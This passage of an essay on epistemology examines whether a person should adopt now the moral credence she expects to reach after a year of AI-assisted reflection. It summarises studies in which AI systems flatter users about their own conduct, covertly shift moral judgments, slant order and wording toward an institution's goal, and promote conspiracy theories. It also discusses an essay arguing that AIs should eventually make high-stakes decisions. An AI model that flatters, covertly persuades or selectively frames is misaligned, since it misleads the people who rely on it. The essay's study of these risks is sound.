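She can then work out how much of the forecast depends on her fondness. Suppose that if she ends at 0.1, it will be because the studies have lowered her credence that crickets feel pain to about 0.17, with no change in her values. Her expected future credence that they feel pain is then 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.17, or about 0.60. If she trusts the studies, she should raise her present credence from 0.5 to 0.60 now. Multiplying this by 0.60, the figure for her present view of how much insect pain matters, gives 0.36. So even if she sets aside the change in her values, she should raise her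 credence that insect farming is wrong from 0.30 to 0.36. If she counts that change as learning too, she should raise it to 0.54.

If moral claims are objectively true, her fondness gives her little reason to go much above 0.36, because that fondness would depend on whether she had spent the year keeping crickets or working on a farm, not on how much insect pain matters. If moral claims express attitudes, she may go higher because she would like to become tender toward crickets, but she already has that ideal and doesn't need a forecast to adopt it. If they concern her idealized values, she has to explain why ideal reflection would include keeping crickets in her kitchen but not working on the farm.

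## What studies show about AI influence on moral judgment

To correct her forecast, the woman in the insect-farming case has to estimate how likely an AI system is to bring her to 0.9 through persuasion instead of sound reasoning. So far she has only assumed a figure of 0.40. Experiments on AI persuasion, moral advice and flattery give her a better basis for this estimate, but most measure how much people's views change, not whether they change in the right direction.

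### Why a shift of opinion is not yet a distortion

Suppose people's average credence that insect farming is wrong rises by ten points after they talk to an AI system about it. The size of the rise doesn't show whether they learned something about pain in crickets or the system wore them down.

On factual questions, researchers can test whether being persuaded by an AI system is evidence that a claim is true by having the system argue for true claims with some people and for false claims with others. If both groups move ten points toward the claims they hear, being persuaded is no evidence of truth. If people move ten points toward true claims and only two toward false ones, it is some evidence.

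Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers would need indirect measures of whether AI improves moral judgment. They could count people's factual errors before and after using an AI system, check whether people judge a case the same way when its wording changes, and ask them to state the opposing view well enough to satisfy someone who holds it. They could also have everyone hear the system argue both sides, and see whether final opinions depend on which side came first. A comparison group that spent the same time thinking without AI would show how much of any gain came from the system.

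### Systems that set out to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance on UK policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade by supplying information. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

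Compared with that group, the AI systems moved people about 13 points toward the stance. No class of human persuaders did as well:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

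The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters, and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

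That last comparison uses averages for only 13 groups, so it can't show much about how any one person responds to a false claim. But other results in the study also suggest that people could not tell good information from bad. They were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. So if the woman feels well informed about crickets after a conversation, that is poor evidence that she has learned accurate information.

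In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it was long by the field's standards.

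These figures don't directly show how much distortion the woman should expect. They measure agreement with a policy rather than credence, and an AI she asks for help isn't instructed to win her over to a particular side. Some of the 13 points may also reflect learning, since the debaters picked stances they expected to argue well, and a stance may be easy to argue for because the evidence favours it. Some individual shifts were larger than the average. Among people who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. So people often change sides within a quarter of an hour, at least on policy questions and in the short run.

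### Moral advice

Views on policy might be easier to shift than moral judgments because policy disputes are partly about facts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgments directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if it was below.

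Ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Regression to the mean could explain part of this. Someone who gives an unusually extreme rating one day will tend to give a more moderate one later, because chance contributed to the first. The chatbot always argued toward the midpoint, so ratings would have drifted that way even if its arguments had no effect. The ratings that started furthest from the overall average of about 6 also moved most, as regression to the mean would produce. The neutral conversations are a weak check because they covered both high and low ratings, whose drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further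 analyses ruled the problem out, but only 26 people contributed to the comparison that included the push toward strictness. Until someone repeats the experiment with more people, it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the effect or on its apparent strengthening over two weeks.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it, so similar ratings are only indirect evidence.

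*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), examines what makes moral advice persuasive. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that AI advice could change answers to trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Landes and colleagues instead used ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, and participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

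In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that favoured one option or the other. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people saw how good the adviser was before it gave the advice being tested. Some used a version that gave sensible answers, while others used one that gave poor answers and might recommend daily interpretive dance to someone whose colleagues were neglecting a group project. Participants recognised the second version as much worse, but its later advice about the laptop or a used car influenced them about as much as the sensible version's did. The sensible version's altruistic advice moved answers about 6 points towards altruism,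 and its selfish advice moved them about 18 points towards selfishness.

In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, with absurd reasons, or with only a restatement of the dilemma. One absurd reason was that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. Advice with good reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice with only the restatement, and across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points toward selfishness. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none.

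*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment with a similar result. The paper suggests that people find moral dilemmas a burden, so they welcome almost any advice that relieves them of it.

This is bad news for someone who hopes to be moved only by arguments. But anybody could have thought of the reasons in the laptop dilemma, such as that $300 is more than $200, and people gain little from reading reasons they already have. These experiments don't show whether information that is new to most people, such as research on how crickets respond to injury, persuades more than a bare verdict.

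Distrust of AI seems to do little to protect people from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a 12-country study of 6,896 people, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. They adjusted their judgments more when the advice followed moral rules than when it aimed at the best overall consequences.

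*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers found large language models favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas and say "no" more often than "yes". If so, the woman might get conflicting answers if she asked whether insect farming is wrong and then whether it is acceptable. She could detect such a bias by asking both questions.

### Flattery about one's own conduct

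An AI system can also distort someone's judgment by agreeing with her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common it is in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

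Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical AI system. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

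| Experiment | Feeling in the right, flattering minus critical | Willingness to repair, flattering minus critical |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its apparent source detectably affected these two judgments. People rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more willing to return to the system that wrote them. Some described the system as objective or fair even when it merely repeated their own view.

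The experiments compare flattery with criticism, so they do not show how far flattery moves someone from the judgment she would have reached alone. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but people often took neutral replies as approval. The live conversations also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that the effect is a distortion, because the flattering reply contradicted the judgment of many people with no stake in the matter, though that judgment came from one online community with its own norms.

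In the woman's case, flattery could counteract persuasion. If she tells the AI system that she is thinking of investing in a cricket farm, a system that tends to approve of its users' plans would make her too comfortable with insect farming, and a final credence of 0.1 could be too low. These results give her a reason to question her earlier assumption that only sound reasoning would take her to 0.1, at least if she will be asking about her own conduct.

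### How models revise their own opinions

If the woman asks an AI system to reason through the question for her, she also needs to know whether its reasoning responds to arguments or only reinforces its first impression. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A martingale is a quantity whose expected later value equals its present value. The expectation form of Reflection requires a person's credence to be a martingale according to her own expectations.

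They recorded a model's credence before and after it reasoned about each of many questions, then fitted a straight line predicting the change from the starting credence:

change = M × starting credence + constant + error

M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.10 and a model starts with a credence of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its revision on the first will on average be 0.05 higher than its revision on the second. A positive score means that the higher the starting credence, the more the revision tends to favour the claim. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

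The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The models worked on forecasting questions, decisions about whether to accept academic papers, and disputes from a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their views. Each model did the tasks with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to favour its initial belief. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit disputes, which were the most value-laden. Each score covers only one step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long chain.

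Telling the models to think critically reduced entrenchment somewhat in forecasting but not reliably elsewhere. DeepSeek R1, which was built for extended reasoning, had the lowest scores on the Reddit disputes, at about 0.05, but He and colleagues did not study such models systematically. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed detectably from zero, and on the Reddit disputes only 4 of 18 did. This might mean hearing both sides reduces entrenchment. But several of the scores that were not detectably different from zero were as large as those from step-by-step reasoning, so the debate results may be noisier. On academic papers, 11 of the 18 debate scores were detectably positive.

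The expectation form concerns the credence a reasoner expects to reach, as Weisberg's objection shows, and a model might not expect its own revisions. A positive score therefore does not prove that a model violates the form. A model that knew its score and could predict its revisions from it would violate the form unless it changed its starting credence. The woman can use the score in the same way. If she knows that a model entrenches, its later confidence in its first answer deserves less weight than it would otherwise.

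A score of zero would not rule out predictable influence either. If a model raised every credence by 0.05, its revisions would be completely predictable, but M would be zero because the constant in the equation would absorb the whole rise. The woman's forecast has this form, since she expects an average rise of 0.24 on a single question. To detect a lean toward one side, researchers would have to examine the constant as well as the slope.

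In forecasting, where the answers later became known, He and colleagues found that models with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. They could not show the same for academic papers, and the Reddit disputes had no answers to compare with. They had to measure each credence by asking GPT-4o to judge how confident the text sounded, though its judgments agreed fairly closely with those of two human raters. Random errors in judging the starting credence would tend to make the slope negative, so such errors can't explain the positive scores.

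### Evidence of improvement

The clearest evidence that AI dialogue can improve beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In work that Landes and colleagues describe, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and the drop had not changed significantly two months later. If the theories were false, this was an improvement. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues finding that AI systems can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. So the fact that people change their beliefs after talking with an AI system does not by itself show that they can tell when it is right.

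Hackenburg and colleagues cite another encouraging result. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet does. In the persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

There is much less comparable evidence about moral judgment. Landes and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated AI moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from a moral expert. But people have also rated flattering replies as higher in quality, so a high rating can't show that advice improved anyone's judgment.

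The experiments on moral advice come closest to a test because the AI argued in both directions. Its advice moved people toward selfishness or altruism, and toward strictness or leniency, depending on which the researchers had chosen, so much of the movement reflected that choice. This is good evidence that people can be led, but it does not show that they would have judged worse after hearing both sides. None of these experiments measured whether people's moral judgments became more consistent or people understood opposing reasons better.

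### What a year might do

None of these studies followed anyone through months of moral reflection. Most participants had one short conversation per question, often about a stance or dilemma the researchers had chosen. The woman would choose her own questions, read the studies herself, talk to friends and come back to the same arguments many times.

The effects of her repeated conversations might add up, or she might become harder to persuade as she learned the subject. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens to one person as she learns. The effects faded over time, which suggests that a conversation in her first month would have little direct influence on her credence at the end of the year, but she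 would probably still be talking to the system in the last week. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations is an open question.

She therefore can't determine from these results whether 0.40 is the right probability to assign to reaching 0.9 through persuasion. But they make a figure near zero hard to defend if the system will argue for one side. If it won't, she would first need to know which way that system leans.

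## Whether to defer to the expected output of AI-assisted reflection

The woman in the insect-farming case has credence 0.30 that insect farming is wrong, and she expects to average 0.54 after a year of AI-assisted reflection. Someone who thinks she should move to 0.54 today might argue like this:

1. A judgment that she reaches with a capable AI system's help will take in more considerations than her present judgment and contain fewer errors.
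2. She can partly foresee that judgment.
3. Anyone who can foresee the judgment of a better-placed judge should adopt it.
4. So she should adopt the foreseen judgment now.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and each premise is sometimes true. But hearing more arguments can leave her worse informed if someone chose them to support a particular conclusion. Her forecast may also just repeat what she already believes, and two judges who both seem better placed than she is may disagree with each other.

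### How true arguments can mislead

An AI adviser chooses which arguments the woman hears, their order, and how forcefully to present them. Under Qualified Reflection, she must adopt now a credence she foresees having later only if she is certain that she will update as she now thinks right and that what she takes as evidence will be true. An adviser that never tells her anything false meets the second condition, but it can still lead her to update in a way she now thinks wrong.

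Suppose that ten good studies have looked for signs of pain in crickets. If crickets feel pain, six of the ten found such signs, and if they don't, three did. The woman starts with credence 0.5 that crickets feel pain. She asks the adviser for three studies, and all three report signs of pain. If the adviser drew them at random, the chance of this was 1/6 if crickets feel pain and 1/120 if they don't, so her credence should rise to about 0.95. But if the adviser shows people only the studies that found signs of pain, the same three accurate reports should leave her credence at 0.5, because the adviser could have produced three such studies whether or not crickets feel pain.

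Grünwald and Halpern trace a family of well-known puzzles to this mistake in *Updating Probabilities*. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors and reveals a goat. If the contestant considers only that the car is not behind the open door, the two closed doors seem equally likely to hide it. But the host would never have opened the door with the car. Once she allows for this, the door she picked keeps its original chance of 1/3 and the other closed door has 2/3.

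According to Grünwald and Halpern, a listener can safely ignore how an informant chooses what to reveal if and only if the listener was equally likely to hear the same thing in every situation where it is true. They find that this condition holds rather rarely. A random draw of studies meets it, but the adviser that shows only one kind of study does not.

The woman could correct her mistake by updating on the fact that the adviser showed her these three studies, as well as on what they found. To do that, she needs some idea of how the adviser chooses studies. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it shows only studies that found signs of pain, her credence should rise only to about 0.70 instead of 0.95, because a selective adviser is far more likely than one choosing at random to show her three such studies.

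The order and force of the arguments raise a similar problem. Someone who conditionalizes on a set of facts ends up with the same credence whatever order she hears them in, unless the order is itself evidence. If the woman expects her verdict to depend on which side speaks last, she expects to fail the first condition.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how language models present facts when they have a goal. For each of 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, they gave a model three facts in favour and three against. They asked for a neutral summary, and then for a summary on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. They did not tell the model how to pursue that goal.

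The twelve tested model configurations rarely left facts out. Dropping one of the three unfavourable facts would have counted as 0.33 on the measure of selection, and no configuration shifted by more than about 0.03. The models changed the order and the wording instead. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording moved toward the institution's goal by 0.15 to 0.30. One example of such wording is "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900.

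Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries but not their effect on readers, so the results don't show how far anyone's credence would move. A model can easily fit six facts into a summary, but an adviser has to leave out most of the thousands of things there are to say about insect farming, so selection may matter more to the woman than it did in these tests.

Requiring an adviser to be truthful helps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it, and about nine in ten of the theories were false. With no instruction to be accurate, it raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate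 arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0. So with that instruction, being persuaded of a view was some evidence that the view was true. But the model still led people toward mostly false theories, probably in part with true statements, since fact-checking rated only about 6% of its claims for those theories as false.

Even if the woman allows for the adviser's choices, they can still influence what she does. Imagine that she will refuse a gift of cricket flour for her food bank if her credence that insect farming is wrong reaches 0.5. An adviser designed to make her refuse could choose an inquiry that is certain to count against insect farming if insect farming is wrong, and has a 3/7 chance of counting against it if it is not. The adviser reports the result honestly, and she knows how the inquiry works. The probability that the result counts against insect farming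 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. If it does, her credence will rise to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and she will refuse. Otherwise her credence will fall to 0. Her expected future credence is still 0.30, so she satisfies Reflection, but she has a 60% chance of refusing the flour. If the inquiry settled the question instead, that chance would be only 30%.

This also shows that an adviser's selection cannot explain her forecast if she will correct for it, because her average would then stay at 0.30. It can contribute to the expected rise to 0.54 only if she won't correct for it.

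Newspapers, friends and her own reading habits also filter the arguments she sees, and she has less chance of getting the other seven studies from them by asking. So the first premise is plausible if she compares an adviser she can question with how she would otherwise learn about crickets, but much less plausible if she has no idea how the adviser chooses arguments.

### When a forecast carries new information

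The woman's forecast is a present belief based on what she already knows about crickets, herself and the AI system, so it doesn't give her extra support just because it concerns the future. Suppose reading an argument that compares crickets with shrimp has already raised her credence from 0.25 to 0.30. If she predicts that she will end at 0.9 because she will still find the argument persuasive, and then raises her credence because of that prediction, she counts the argument twice.

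Her present credence and her forecast would still conflict, so something needs correcting or explaining. But she has reason to move toward the forecast only if it rests on something she left out when she arrived at 0.30.

Other people's results could supply this. Suppose she learns that 100 people who started with her views have already spent such a year, and that 55 finished at 0.9 and 45 at 0.1, for an average of 0.54. The split gives her a better forecast of where she will end up, but also a reason to trust that outcome less. All 100 considered the same question, so whichever answer is correct, a large group moved away from it. Where someone finished must have depended heavily on something other than whether insect farming is wrong, such as their temperament or the order in which they heard the arguments.

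If 95 of the 100 had finished at 0.9, that might be strong evidence, or the adviser might persuade almost everyone regardless. Briggs discusses a similar case involving LSQ, a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose that only God descending from the clouds to announce it could justify such confidence, and that the drug makes people believe this has happened. The more likely a man is to take the drug, the less his later confidence should count, because the drug would give him that confidence even if God had not descended. Similarly, the woman needs to know whether those 95 people would have finished at 0.9 even if the adviser had argued for insect farming.

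She could also do a trial run herself. After a weekend with the AI system, her credence might rise from 0.30 to 0.40, which already accounts for the new arguments she heard. If she now expects the remaining months to raise it further, she should ask why she stopped at 0.40. She may have given the weekend's arguments too little weight, or she may expect the system to wear her down.

Trends in informed opinion can matter even when she doesn't know the reasons behind them. If specialists in insect nervous systems had steadily become more inclined to think that crickets feel pain, she could infer that they had probably found evidence for it, though she would have to consider whether fashion or funding explained the trend instead. The same applies to arguments she has seen but not weighed. If a paper she has skimmed and plans to read properly later changed the minds of two careful friends, their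 reaction is evidence about the paper that her 0.30 may not yet reflect.

She can find out what her forecast adds by listing the reasons behind her present credence and those behind the forecast, then crossing out any that appear on both lists. Only the reasons left on the forecast's list can support changing her credence.

### When advisers would lead to different verdicts

Suppose the woman can spend her year with either of two AI systems. She is sure that the first would bring her credence to 0.9 and the second to 0.2, and she will toss a coin to choose between them, so her expected future credence is 0.55.

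The coin has no bearing on insects. So her present credence that insect farming is wrong should be the same whether she supposes that she will use the first system or the second, and she can't take both later credences at face value. By Briggs's correction, 0.9 minus the expected distortion from the first system has to equal 0.2 minus the expected distortion from the second. The two distortions must therefore differ by 0.7:

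| Present credence | Expected distortion, first system | Expected distortion, second system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 0.55 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.30 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | +0.70 | 0 |

If she averages the two verdicts, she assumes the systems would mislead her by equal amounts in opposite directions. That may be reasonable if she knows nothing about either system, but not if she learns that one omits contrary studies.

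She should also weight the average by how trustworthy each system is, but her forecast weights it by how likely she is to use each one. If she used a biased coin with an 80% chance of choosing the first system, her expected future credence would rise to 0.76, although she would have learned nothing about insects. Someone who expects to use an AI system mainly because it is popular makes the same mistake as someone who lets the coin decide.

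Averaging can also go wrong after she has consulted both systems. Suppose each gives her different evidence, neither has selected it to mislead her, and the errors in one set are unrelated to the errors in the other. Her credence that insect farming is wrong starts at 0.30. The first set alone would raise it to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 21. The second set alone would lower it to 0.2, which multiplies the odds by 7/12. Together they raise the odds from 3:7 to 5.25:1, a credence of 0.84. Averaging 0.9 and 0.2 gives only 0.55, which understates the evidence because the first set is much stronger than the second.

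An average may also mean little if the systems disagree only about how much insect pain matters and her idealized values are under-defined.

### Handing decisions to AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published by the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes well beyond asking people to adopt a forecast. The essay argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided those AIs revise their values through philosophical reflection. Such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could decide faster. The essay also argues that every past society made terrible moral errors, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid them.

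One argument in the essay directly supports the third premise. If your drink is poisoned and you would refuse it if you knew, you have a reason not to drink it. Likewise, if you know that further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you have a reason to pursue it now. The argument is persuasive for the drink because reflection would reveal the poison. But the altruist who knows that a novel would turn him into an egoist can also predict what he would come to want, and that prediction gives him no reason to become selfish today.

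Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this reply and sets conditions on handing decisions to an AI that has reflected. People should first have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, holds stable preferences and is good at philosophy. It should also have made good decisions when little was at stake, and people should have spent some time consulting it on important decisions. By these standards, the woman should consult an AI but not yet hand her decision to one, since the essay says current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences.

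Much then depends on how anyone could tell that an AI was good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers. But the philosophers surveyed might rate an AI that shared their views above one that had improved on them. Better evidence would come from philosophers who read the AI's objections to their published arguments and conceded that they had made a mistake.

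Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping humans in charge, with AI as their adviser, to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The veto would make his play worse, but anyone can look up Carlsen's results, and no similar record exists for moral judgment. The essay's better argument is that people would reject the advice they most needed, since the errors they have failed to correct are the ones they least want to correct. The woman should take this seriously. If she accepts only comfortable conclusions, a year of advice will leave her worst mistakes in place. Yet she would also be repelled if the AI were badly wrong, so her resistance is poor evidence of whether it is right.

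*For A Deep Reflection*, another 2026 post by the same writer, argues that humanity should reflect carefully before it settles other star systems. The idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal of a "Long Reflection", but with AI help it might take only a few years. People who had gone into space a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and people today might take factory farming. The writer replies that anyone who doubts that reflection improves decisions should want less of it than we do now, since we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already.

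That reply supports more reflection, but it doesn't establish what anyone should believe before the reflection has happened. The history of moral error does give the woman a reason to doubt the common assumption that insects don't matter. She should not rely on that history too heavily, though, because every society that judges the past by its own values will think that morality has improved, even if its values have merely changed.

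A reader commenting on the post objects that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain of reasoning that is never checked against the world will probably go wrong. If each of 20 steps is 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all are sound is only about 36%. A defender of Deep Reflection can answer that errors don't accumulate this way across several short arguments for the same conclusion, and that an AI system can recheck each step. But if the same system does the checking, it may miss the same mistakes twice. The woman can avoid part of the problem by also observing crickets.

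### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that an AI system can't do this for them, because people learn to judge by making the effort to see themselves from outside. Someone who asks a chatbot for the verdict skips that effort and so doesn't get better at judging.

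The essay states the case for deference generously. People care more about one victim they can identify than about thousands they can't, and they neglect future generations. If an AI system reliably did better, refusing to follow it would start to look like negligence. The essay answers that moral judgment depends on sympathy, which people develop with family and neighbours before they extend it to strangers, and that guidance that doesn't connect with their sympathies will eventually feel like tyranny.

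This objection has less force against the woman than against someone who wants an AI to decide for them. When she imagines how she would judge insect farming after hearing both sides, she is doing something close to what Smith recommended. She would not be doing this if she asked the AI to predict her verdict and adopted its answer.

Another version of the objection doesn't depend on the worth of moral understanding. To correct for distortion, the woman has to recognise a weak argument or a one-sided summary. If she lets the AI system do her moral thinking for a year, she may become worse at this. Her final credence would then deserve less trust, and she would be less able to notice the problem.

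The best reply is that other people, or other animals, may be harmed while she practises. We don't let trainee surgeons operate alone just because they learn more that way. Smith's method may also be unreliable for insects, because an imagined spectator modelled on her family and neighbours is likely to share their indifference to crickets.

Cosmos Institute accepts some AI help. The writer, a parent, is happy to use AI to explain to a child why the sea is salty, but not why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. Insect farming raises both factual and moral questions. The woman could rely on the AI system for what is known about how crickets respond to injury. When she considers how much their pain matters, she could use it only to raise objections, which she would have to answer herself.

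### Partial deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers AI systems that are reliably better than their users in some field, such as reading medical scans. Under the view he calls AI Preemptionism, users should replace their own reasons with such a system's verdict. Lange prefers to treat the verdict as one reason among others, though normally a weighty one. He thinks users should withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the system's validated field, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

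The best argument for full deference is the AI's track record. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 60% correctly. If she sometimes prefers her own answer when they disagree, without a special reason, she will be right less often than if she always follows the system.

But she can give her own opinion some weight without overruling the system. If her errors and the system's are independent, the system is right about 93% of the time when she agrees with it and about 86% of the time when she does not. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in both cases. In this example, partial deference never changes which answer she accepts, but it gives her a more accurate idea of how much to trust the system.

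The track-record argument is weak in the woman's case because a moral adviser's record is hard to check. Under Lange's first test, her question about insect farming probably falls outside any validated field, though parts of it, such as what the studies found, may fall within one. Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the requirements for deference.

Partial deference is still best for her, because she expects to learn something during the year but also expects the year to distort her judgment. To decide how far to defer, she needs to find out how large the distortion would be.

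### Checks on the adviser and on herself

Before the year begins, she can test the AI system on smaller moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to use silk or glue traps. These tests can reveal some ways the process might fail, but they can't show which answers are correct.

**Consulting independent advisers** tests whether her verdict depends on which system she uses. She should put the same question to systems from different companies, without telling one what another said. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that governments could require leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before handing the AIs power. Agreement is much stronger evidence if the systems don't share their errors. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and she starts out undecided. If their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If the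 second always repeats the first, they are right only 80% of the time. Systems that learned from much the same text probably fall somewhere in between.

**She should ask for the best case on both sides.** This tests the first condition of Qualified Reflection, that she will respond to the arguments rather than to how the adviser selects and arranges them. She can toss a coin on each small question to decide which side goes first. If the side that goes last usually wins, order is affecting her judgment. She should also ask what each case left out. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversation with a second one that corrected its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. So a rebuttal can undo one-sided persuasion, but one that comes last may also have too much influence.

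She can close the conversation and write down from memory why she changed her mind. If she remembers only that the case seemed overwhelming, she is probably more confident than what she learned justifies, and she is again failing the first condition. If she can state the reasons, she should check the factual ones in sources that the adviser did not choose. This tests the second condition, that what she takes as evidence is true. Her impression of having learned a lot cannot replace this check. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and saw it as about equally unbiased in both cases.

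**She should wait and judge again without the adviser** to test whether her verdict depends on its continuing influence. She should record her credence, stay away from the system for a month and then answer the question again. If her credence has fallen, she may have forgotten good reasons, so she should reread her notes before deciding what the change means. If the notes restore her confidence, the problem was probably memory. If they no longer convince her, the adviser's fluency or company probably contributed to her earlier confidence. If her judgment lasts, she can at least rule out the adviser's continuing influence as a source of distortion, though the judgment may still be wrong, since people can hold false beliefs for years.

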